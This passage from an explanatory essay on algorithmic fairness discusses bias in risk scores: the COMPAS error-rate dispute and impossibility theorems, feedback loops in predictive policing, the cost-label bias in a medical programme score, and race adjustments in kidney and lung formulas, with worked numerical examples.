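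The developers had excluded indigenous status, yet predicted risk was 1.0 for indigenous children and 0.78 for others. These figures appear to be ratios between groups, not probabilities, which would mean other children were about four-fifths as likely as indigenous children to get a high-risk prediction. The audit also found that predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, which is a plausible explanation for the disparity if indigenous families are poorer on average.

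The comparison shows that leaving out indigenous status did not remove the disparity. It does not show how much the omission reduced the disparity, because the auditors report no version of the model that included indigenous status. It also does not show that the scores were too high for indigenous children, who may have entered the programme, the outcome the model predicts, more often than other children.

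That programme involves separating children from their families. The developers had tried five candidate labels and chosen this one because the model could predict it best, rather than because it came closest to the violations of children's rights that the system was supposed to prevent. Whether a child is separated also depends on judges, the agency's capacity and whether the case reaches the agency. Children who were citizens got high-risk predictions at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, many of whom lacked a national identity number and were probably missing from the records. A low score could mean that nobody offered these foreign children help.

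The headline accuracy figure did not reflect any of this. It was 0.94, where 1 means that the model ranks every child who was later separated above every child who was not. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and at the alert threshold the model flagged 73% of them. By those figures, 1,000 children would produce 50 alerts, about two of them for children who were later separated. The developers had also left children aged 16 and 17 out of the training and testing data, but the system still scored them.

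Galdon Clavell and Magaard are reporting on the work of their own organisation, Eticas. When the government announced the system, Eticas publicly warned that it would act as a poverty detector. Without the original report, outsiders cannot check the figures.

### What deletion prevents and what it hides

Deleting the protected attribute still prevents the most blatant discrimination and often reduces the rest. A model without the attribute cannot give two otherwise identical applicants different scores because of it. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, tells employers that the law forbids such direct discrimination by an algorithm in the great majority of cases. Deletion can also shrink the disparity, as it did in the netball example.

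As with American credit files, an institution that does not record an attribute such as race cannot see what disparities remain. Ali and colleagues could read the sex of their audience from Facebook's reports but needed voter records and a map to estimate its race. Bannor suspects that ethnicity also affects who sees job advertisements, but she had results only for sex and age. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the same objection to the child-welfare model, because leaving out such attributes made the disparity impossible to monitor through the model's own variables. They recommended that the government record indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

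Deleting the group column can also rule out a better repair. In the earlier example of two districts, the model attributed the effect of the panel's preference to district because it had no group column. A model fitted with that column would attribute the whole difference to group and none to district. The developer could then enter the same group for every applicant when calculating scores, and all applicants would score the same. This works because the panel's prejudice depended only on group membership. If its members had also disliked district X because of who lived there, part of the penalty would remain tied to district.

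## 2016 to 2021: crime risk scores and the conflict between measures of fairness

An auditor who knows which group each person belongs to can compare a system's error rates across groups. The best-known such comparison examined COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts whether people accused of crimes will offend again. It started a dispute that checking the figures could not settle, because the two sides measured fairness differently. Researchers soon proved that no realistic score could satisfy both measures.

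In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire. The software turned their answers and criminal records into scores from 1 to 10 for the risks of committing another crime, committing a violent crime, and failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and courts elsewhere used such scores at other stages, from setting bond to sentencing. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that made COMPAS famous, reported that the questionnaire had 137 questions and that the developer, Northpointe, did not disclose how it calculated the scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that the company, now called Equivant, has since said that its pretrial risk score uses only six inputs and that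 the other questions concern a defendant's needs.

### ProPublica's count

A companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, but traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not. The reporters compared scores with outcomes for 7,214 people, treating a medium or high score as a flag for risk of reoffending.

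| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of people who were arrested again whom the score had not flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who were arrested again, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate.

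Among defendants who were not arrested again, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high score. White defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than black defendants who were arrested again to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

A stricter threshold did not remove the gap. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white ones. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black people as for white people, and still 1.7 times as high after she allowed for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

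### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The company instead compared how often flagged defendants in each group had a new arrest, and the rates were close, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica compared people with the same score from 1 to 10 and found similar rates of new arrests in both groups. This property is called calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain its appeal. If the same score stood for different risks in two groups, a judge would have a reason to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

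COMPAS did not have this property for men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that women in Broward County with a score of seven were arrested again about as often as men with a score of five, so ignoring sex overstated women's risk. At St George's, ignoring sex would have protected women from a penalty. Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Wisconsin uses separate tools for each sex, and its Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because it makes the predictions more accurate.

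Both sides also overlooked an error in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest. This wrongly left 998 people with new arrests in the file. Without them, the overall base rate falls from 45% to 36%, and the rates fall to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Precision falls to 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants, so nearly half of all flagged people had no new arrest.

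ProPublica's main finding holds after the correction. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the gap in precision grows from four points to about six and a flag is less reliable for everyone.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from how the measures are defined. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, PPV is the precision, and FNR is the false negative rate.

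- The outcome occurs for pN people, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
- A share PPV of all flags is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one.
- The wrong flags fall on the (1 − p)N people without the outcome, and dividing by that number gives the false positive rate, FPR.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, and the system has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people have the outcome and the system correctly flags 300 of them. Because its precision is 60%, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people without the outcome, which is a false positive rate of 40%.

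In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so 400 people have the outcome, and the system correctly flags 240 of them. It also wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people who do not have the outcome, a false positive rate of 27%.

Chouldechova used this formula to prove that a system with equal precision in two groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the base rates differ. The only exceptions are a system that finds nobody and one with 100% precision, which a crime score cannot come close to. With 100% precision, there are no wrong flags, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

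Developers can still choose which measure to give up. They could equalise the false positive rates in the example at 27% and keep precision at 60%, but the false negative rate in the first group would rise from 40% to 60%, and the system would miss 300 of 500 people rather than 200. They could instead set both error rates to 40% in both groups, but precision in the second group would fall to 50%, making a flag less reliable there than in the first group. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that the first option would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to around 70%. She thought that letting precision differ, for instance through different thresholds, may be preferable in at least some cases.

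Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by leaving the threshold to the judge. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

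Call the average score of people with the outcome y and that of people without it x. If a score is calibrated, all the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, which can be rearranged:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If y is 0.7 in both groups, x must be 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.2 in a group with a base rate of 40%. A score can meet all three conditions exactly only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, in which case y is 1 and x is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. These results apply to any method of producing scores, including a human expert's estimates.

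In Broward County, recorded reoffending rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the predictions were far from perfect. Northpointe therefore could not have removed the gap ProPublica found without creating one in its own measure of fairness. Any institution with such data has to choose which measure to satisfy, as Amsterdam later did for its fraud model.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

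The proofs do not establish which measure matters more. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal false positive rates are poor evidence of unfairness, because they can arise even when a court applies the same standard to everyone. They favor a single risk threshold, set by weighing the benefit of preventing crime against the burden of detention. If preventing a crime is worth twice the burden of detaining someone, a court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 50%.

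Suppose a court uses this threshold, its scores are exactly right, and every defendant has a risk of either 20% or 60%. Each group has 100 defendants, and 50 in group A and 25 in group B have the higher risk.

- In group A the court detains 50 people, 20 of whom would not have offended. Another 40 harmless people go free, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%.
- In group B the court detains 25 people, 10 of whom would not have offended. Another 60 harmless people go free, so the rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%.

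The false negative rates are 25% in group A and 50% in group B. This resembles the pattern ProPublica found, though this court made no distinction between the groups. Its error rates depend on how many people in each group have risks well above or well below the threshold. The court would be applying a double standard if it used a lower threshold for group A, detaining people at risks for which it released people from group B.

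A false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. If police begin to arrest people from group A for minor drug offences, and the court releases all 40 of the harmless people brought before it as a result, the false positive rate in group A falls from 33% to 20%, although the group is worse off. Worse predictions can also improve the rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel took the Broward County data and blurred the scores of black defendants by averaging high risks with low ones. The false positive rates of black and white defendants became equal only when the blurred scores were barely better than chance.

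Corbett-Davies and Goel also estimated how a court that detains defendants with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending could best equalise its false positive rates. It would have to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. The court would then detain some white defendants who were less dangerous than some of the black defendants it released. They expect that black communities would suffer most of the additional crime, since most violence happens between people who know each other.

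This is a good answer to the charge that COMPAS held black defendants to a stricter standard, but it does not settle who should bear the harm from mistakes. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between the groups equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added ten months, black defendants in Broward County with no new arrest would have served about two months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest, a difference that their later conduct would not justify.

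Officials who apply a single threshold also treat detention as equally harmful to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the harm may vary, and that a policymaker might, for instance, set a higher threshold for single parents. But they want officials to account for such differences openly when setting the threshold, not by altering the estimate of risk.

Calibration, Northpointe's preferred measure, also has weaknesses. It guarantees that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but not that the developer made a serious effort to distinguish between individuals. A bank could, for example, score applicants by postcode alone and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If black and white residents of each postcode defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, yet the bank could turn down nearly all black applicants, including many who would have repaid.

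### An arrest is not a crime

The discussion so far has treated a new arrest as a new crime, but in many cases police never identify the offender. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably committed another crime without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, all the comparisons between groups may be misleading.

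If police catch 60% of the people who reoffend in group A and 40% in group B, a 24% risk of a new arrest corresponds to a 40% risk of reoffending in group A and a 60% risk in group B. A score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests would be the same for two people with these risks. It would pass Northpointe's test even though it overstates the danger from group A relative to group B. A single threshold on that score would hold both groups to the same risk of arrest but to different risks of reoffending.

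Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the label perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but how much these errors matter depends on the offence. They cite evidence that American police are considerably more likely to arrest black and Hispanic people than white people for the same drug offences. For violent crime, the racial make-up of those arrested is in line with what victims report. They therefore recommend training models to predict violent arrests, though many existing tools count any new offence.

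The general COMPAS score was one of these, since Northpointe's guide defined its target as any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. But ProPublica also tested the violence score, counting only arrests for violent crimes. The false positive rates were 38% for black defendants and 18% for white ones, so the gap does not come only from drug arrests. The violence score was much less precise than the general one, since only about one in five people it flagged was arrested for a violent crime.

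Biased arrests also affect the features. If police arrest black drug sellers more often than white ones, a black defendant will have a longer record than a white defendant who has done the same things. When the label is unbiased, a model that knows each defendant's race can correct for this by giving past drug arrests less weight for black defendants. It cannot learn this correction from a biased label, which contains the same distortion.

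### How patrols create their own evidence

Predictive policing systems can create the feedback loop mentioned earlier, because their recommendations affect what police record next. Some predict who is likely to be involved in crime. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old black man with no violent record, to warn him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list" of those likely to be involved in violence. Other systems predict where crime is likely to happen, and the best known was PredPol.

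PredPol adapted a method for forecasting the aftershocks of earthquakes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate λ in area r at time t:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the area's usual crime rate, and the sum runs over earlier incidents there, at times t_i. The parameter θ determines how much each incident raises the forecast, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades. Each day the department sends patrols to the areas with the highest forecasts. The formula does not use data on race or income, but it cannot distinguish an area with more crime from one where police record more of it.

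In a simple hypothetical case, two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each month police send their patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The patrol finds ten crimes wherever it goes, and nobody records any crime in the other district.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 1's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
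| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 year | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| After 2 years | 300 | 40 | 88% |

The patrol never visits District 2, so the police never learn that it has as much crime as the district they patrol. The forecasts also look excellent in a test, because every newly recorded crime happened in the district the software picked. A starting gap of 51 to 49 would have had the same effect, even if it arose by chance.

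Much of the growth comes from sending the whole patrol to one place, just as the cut-off widened the gap between groups in the earlier invitations example. If police instead divided patrol time in proportion to the records, they would find six crimes a month in District 1 and four in District 2. The records would stay at 60 to 40, so the old error would persist without growing. With equal patrols, police would find five crimes a month in each district, and District 1's share of the records would fall from 60% to 55% over a year.

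### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in real records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because a national health survey measured drug use independently of the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each small area by combining the survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics.

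Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which areas it would have chosen for extra patrols. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. In a second run, they assumed that patrols would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records for later forecasts. The gap between predicted crime in the targeted areas and in the rest of the city then grew steadily.

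PredPol objected that its product did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it used the most objective data available, such as records of car theft. Others pointed out that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may differ from a map of drug crime.

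Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. She cited research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social venues. She also argued that the second run does not depend on the map of drug users, because finding more crimes in targeted areas would distort even perfect records.

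That reply is correct, but the 20% was an assumption, and the size of the effect depends on it. The study gives good evidence that Oakland's drug records were a poor guide to drug use and that PredPol's algorithm would have reproduced the pattern in those records. It is weaker evidence about what the company's customers experienced, because they used the software for other crimes.

### How fast the loop runs

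Ensign and colleagues modelled the loop mathematically with an urn of red and black balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A, and black balls for those recorded in district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. Each district's chance of being patrolled therefore equals its share of recorded crimes, which is a milder rule than always sending the officer to the district with more of them.

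When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting numbers. If 60 of the 100 starting balls are red, the share usually settles between 50% and 70%, and running the system longer does not reliably bring it to 50%.

If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of the patrols approaches 100% in the long run, although a fair allocation would give B about 52%.

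By the model's equations, however, concentration is very slow. If the records start at 50 crimes in each district, B's share reaches 60% on average only after about 7,000 recorded crimes, and 90% only after more than a trillion. Complete concentration is therefore unrealistic for a department that divides its patrols in proportion to the records. The danger is greater with a rule like PredPol's, which sends patrols to the places with the highest forecasts.

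Residents' reports also weaken the loop, because people report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the combined effect. In the same example, district A should receive 48% of the patrols. It receives 46% if the system gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries, 38% if discoveries have 90% of the weight, and 9% if they have 99%.

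These figures support PredPol's decision to leave out drug crime, which victims seldom report, and to concentrate on offences such as car theft. Some concern remains, because the model assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report crime. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting varies with how much a community trusts the police. If people in one district have stopped calling, the records will make it look safer than it is. Ensign and colleagues also propose a way to adjust the records before they enter the software, so that it can learn the true crime rates without being modified.

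### Evidence from software in use

There is less evidence about software that police departments actually used. Two years after the Oakland simulation, PredPol's founders reported on a study of its use in Los Angeles. They found that the overall rate of arrests of people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. According to The Markup (2021), their point was that the software did no worse than people.

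That is useful evidence against the claim that PredPol made matters worse in Los Angeles, but it doesn't show that either method was fair. Lum and Isaac had observed that human analysts often work from the same records as the software, and when they do, both would repeat the same errors. The admissions program at St George's also agreed closely with the panel it replaced.

The Markup, an American news organisation, examined predictions that PredPol had issued to police departments. According to Baumann's summary, the software disproportionately targeted black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. This confirms that the pattern in the Oakland simulation extended beyond drug crime and beyond Oakland. The results do not show how much of the difference came from biased records and how much from real differences in crime, because burglary and car theft have no independent measure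 in each neighbourhood like the health survey that Lum and Isaac used for drugs.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023, but other companies still sell software that forecasts where crime will happen. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that revoked federal AI policies he regarded as barriers to innovation.

The European Union has taken a stricter approach. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists predictive policing among the uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, and keep documentation and logs that an auditor can check. Article 5 of the Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2025, but it does not cover predictions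 about places, such as the maps PredPol produced.

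## 2019 to 2026: medical scores built on spending and on race

A hospital can compare what it spends on its patients with their diagnoses and blood tests, whereas there is no complete record of crime to compare with arrests. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The score did not use race. It was trained to predict future spending, and did so about equally well for black and white patients. But it understated how ill black patients were, because less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

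### Why spending looked like a good label

Health systems used the score to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which are expensive because they give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

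A health system would ideally choose the patients who will benefit most, but it cannot know in advance who they are. It assumes that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, so the developer has to find a label for need. This developer chose a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Sicker people generally receive more care, insurers already record the payments, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The choice was also normal for the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

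Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, insurance claims and medical records for 2013 to 2015 of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients, all of whom had insurance. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

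The score was calibrated for cost, in the sense used in the COMPAS dispute, because black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the score only with the costs it was trained to predict would have found almost nothing wrong.

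Average spending did not reveal the problem either. Black patients cost 12% more per year than white patients, but they had 58% more active illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 less. Less of the money spent on them went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers could not say exactly why. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work even when they have insurance, and some doctors treat black patients differently. Distrust may also contribute. In one trial, black patients accepted more preventive care when assigned a black doctor.

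### Two equally ill patients

Suppose Anna and Beth have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Anna sees specialists regularly, and her care cost $12,000 last year. Beth cannot easily leave work for appointments, and her care cost $6,000. A model fitted to insurance claims predicts next year's cost as half of last year's cost plus $1,000 for each condition.

- For Anna it predicts $6,000 + $4,000 = $10,000.
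- For Beth it predicts $3,000 + $4,000 = $7,000.

If the programme takes patients with a predicted cost of at least $9,000, Anna gets a nurse and Beth does not. Both predictions may turn out to be exactly right. With the same past spending, Beth would need six conditions to qualify.

The developer could instead change the label to the number of conditions that flare up next year. If patients like Anna and Beth have equally many flare-ups, a model fitted to that label will score them alike. If missed appointments make Beth's health worse, the model may score her higher than Anna.

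### What the 46.5% and the 84% measure

The study's abstract puts the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" at 17.7%, and estimates that it would be 46.5% if the disparity were corrected. The 17.7% is the black share of all patients above the 97th percentile, although the wording suggests that 17.7% of black patients were getting help. Since black patients made up only 11.9% of the sample, that share might even have looked generous, as the share of minority students at St George's did.

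The 46.5% comes from a simulation. The researchers compared white patients above the cut-off with black patients below it, and swapped them when the black patient had more chronic conditions, until black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is unknown when a score is calculated, and the researchers never replaced a white patient with a sicker white one. The figure shows how unequal the cut-off was, but a better score would probably not produce a group that is 46.5% black.

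Three models that the researchers built themselves give a more realistic idea. All three used the same fitting method and excluded race, differing only in the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
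| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were black. But the patients selected this way accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system whose main aim is to save money. Doctors' judgement had made much less difference. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

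The 84% figure comes from a separate test, in which the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This figure measures how much less the score understated black patients' illness in existing records, not how many more black patients entered a programme or whether anyone's health improved.

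This is still some of the best evidence that a developer can repair a biased system by choosing a better label. The features and fitting method stayed the same, and nobody had to add race to the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) supports the finding with a different statistical test. The black and white patients rated as high-risk differed significantly when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Racial differences remained, though, among patients rated as low-risk.

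A health label also has a weakness, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Someone like Beth, who misses appointments, may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. A count of her recorded conditions would understate her needs, though probably by less than her spending does.

### How race entered the kidney formula

The spending score made black patients look healthier than they were, even though it did not use race. For decades, a formula for kidney function had a similar effect because it included race.

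Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires an infusion and timed samples, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product mainly from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces how race became part of the estimate.

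In 1999, researchers fitted a regression to 1,070 patients from a study of diet and kidney disease and tested it on 558 others. Among people of the same age, sex and measured kidney function (GFR), black patients had more creatinine in their blood. A formula that ignored this would have underestimated their kidney function, so the researchers included a correction for race. A later version multiplied black patients' estimates by 1.21, and a new formula in 2009 multiplied them by 1.159.

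The correction reflected a real pattern in the data, but nobody had established its cause. The researchers suggested that black people have more muscle on average, citing studies that Mohottige and colleagues criticise for unrepresentative samples and poor measurements. Diet could also have contributed. Staff in the original study decided each participant's race by skin colour, and the analysis counted Hispanic and Asian patients as white.

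The multiplier had serious consequences for patients near a cut-off, such as the one for kidney transplants. An American patient not yet on dialysis needs a GFR below 20 to start collecting waiting time. If a black woman's estimate is 18 without the multiplier, she qualifies. The 2009 multiplier raises it to 20.9, so she has to wait until her estimate without it falls to about 17.3. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold significantly sooner when the estimate left out race.

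### The 2021 replacement

Some hospitals dropped the multiplier and gave black patients the result for everyone else. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, instead fitted a new formula without race. They compared the options with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people. The errors below are medians in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A plus sign means the formula made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

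| Creatinine formula | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009 formula without the multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| New formula without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |

In this test, the old formula overestimated black patients' kidney function. The new one underestimates it by about the same amount, and the gap in error between black patients and others is more than twice as large. The new formula helps black patients qualify for a transplant sooner, but it makes other patients look healthier than they are. The result for the old formula depends on how laboratories had measured true kidney function. After Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in method, the old formula's estimates were accurate on average for black participants and too low for the rest, though the gap between the groups stayed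 the same.

These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in any one patient's estimate. For every formula, at least 85% of estimates fell within 30% of the measured rate, but for a patient with a true GFR of 20, that range runs from 14 to 26.

In September 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended the new formula, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021). It also recommended wider testing for cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose level depends less on diet. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free formula using both substances was more accurate and had a smaller gap between groups. If hospitals order the cystatin C test, they have much less need to choose between using race and accepting larger errors.

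### Returning lost waiting time

OPTN, the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, prohibited race-based estimates for transplant candidates from 27 July 2022, but the change could not restore the waiting time that black patients had already lost. That December, its board approved a remedy, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Hospitals had to search for old test results and credit black candidates with the waiting time they would have had under a race-free formula. One patient, whose TikTok video Good Morning America quoted, said that her waiting time had originally started in April 2019 and would have started in 2015 under the new calculation.

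By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting-time credit, according to HealthDay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the median gain at 1.7 years; the average wait in the country is three to five years. Both were reporting on a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, who compared transplant rates before and after the policy change. They linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*. The method cannot exclude every other cause, but people who move up a queue would be expected to get transplants sooner.

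The remedy did not reach everyone. In its first year, 32% of black candidates' listings received credit for extra waiting time, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Some of the others had probably never lost any time, but Mass General Brigham noted that hospitals also varied in how consistently they used the policy. The credit depended on old test results, which patients who had rarely seen a doctor were probably less likely to have. The policy also could not help anyone who had died or had never reached the waiting list.

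### The case for and against race as a feature

Critics of the kidney multiplier object that race is a social category whose meaning differs from country to country. Mohottige and colleagues point to tests in South Africa and Ghana, where formulas with the multiplier performed poorly. If the multiplier captured a biological trait shared by people of African descent, it should have worked there too.

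Williams (2023) replies in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* that the old formula led to the same treatment advice for black and other patients with the same measured GFR. He cites a projection that the new formula will remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not black. Dropping the multiplier from the 2009 formula would class about 981,000 more black adults as having the disease, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. Williams is right that equal treatment at equal measured function is a sensible goal, but the old formula met it only on average, and in Inker's main test it erred against the group with more kidney failure.

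Including race can also help a model correct for incomplete records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines a cancer-risk score that uses family history, which is often missing from black patients' records. A blank entry is therefore less informative about a black patient's risk than about a white patient's. The score underestimated black participants' risk when it left out race, and adding race raised their share of the highest-scoring half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Removing race would have reduced black patients' access to screening. Such a correction needs a reliable label, as with drug arrests in the COMPAS debate.

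In lung tests, adjusting for race can help black people in one setting and harm them in another. Doctors compare the air a patient can blow out with the normal amount for someone of the same age, sex and height. Formulas from 2012 also used race and set a lower normal for black people. If normal is 3.5 litres for a white man and 3.0 for a black man of the same age and height, a black man who blows out 2.6 litres is at 87% of normal. Under a race-averaged formula with a normal of 3.31 litres, he is at 79%. The lower percentage may help him get a diagnosis, treatment or disability payments, but it may also keep him out of a job such as firefighting. In 1978, American safety rules for cotton workers required a racial adjustment to protect black job applicants.

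Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, calculated what the race-averaged lung formula from 2022 assumes. They took the distance it moves the normal for black people towards the normal for white people and divided it by the whole gap:

φ = (race-averaged normal − black normal) / (white normal − black normal)

In the example, this is 0.31/0.5, or 62%, the same as their result for American survey data. The formula therefore behaves as if pollution, poverty and other harmful conditions caused 62% of the gap. An earlier study by the same researchers attributed only about 26% to such conditions. That estimate may be wrong, but every formula includes some assumption about this share, because even one that omits race has to define a normal value.

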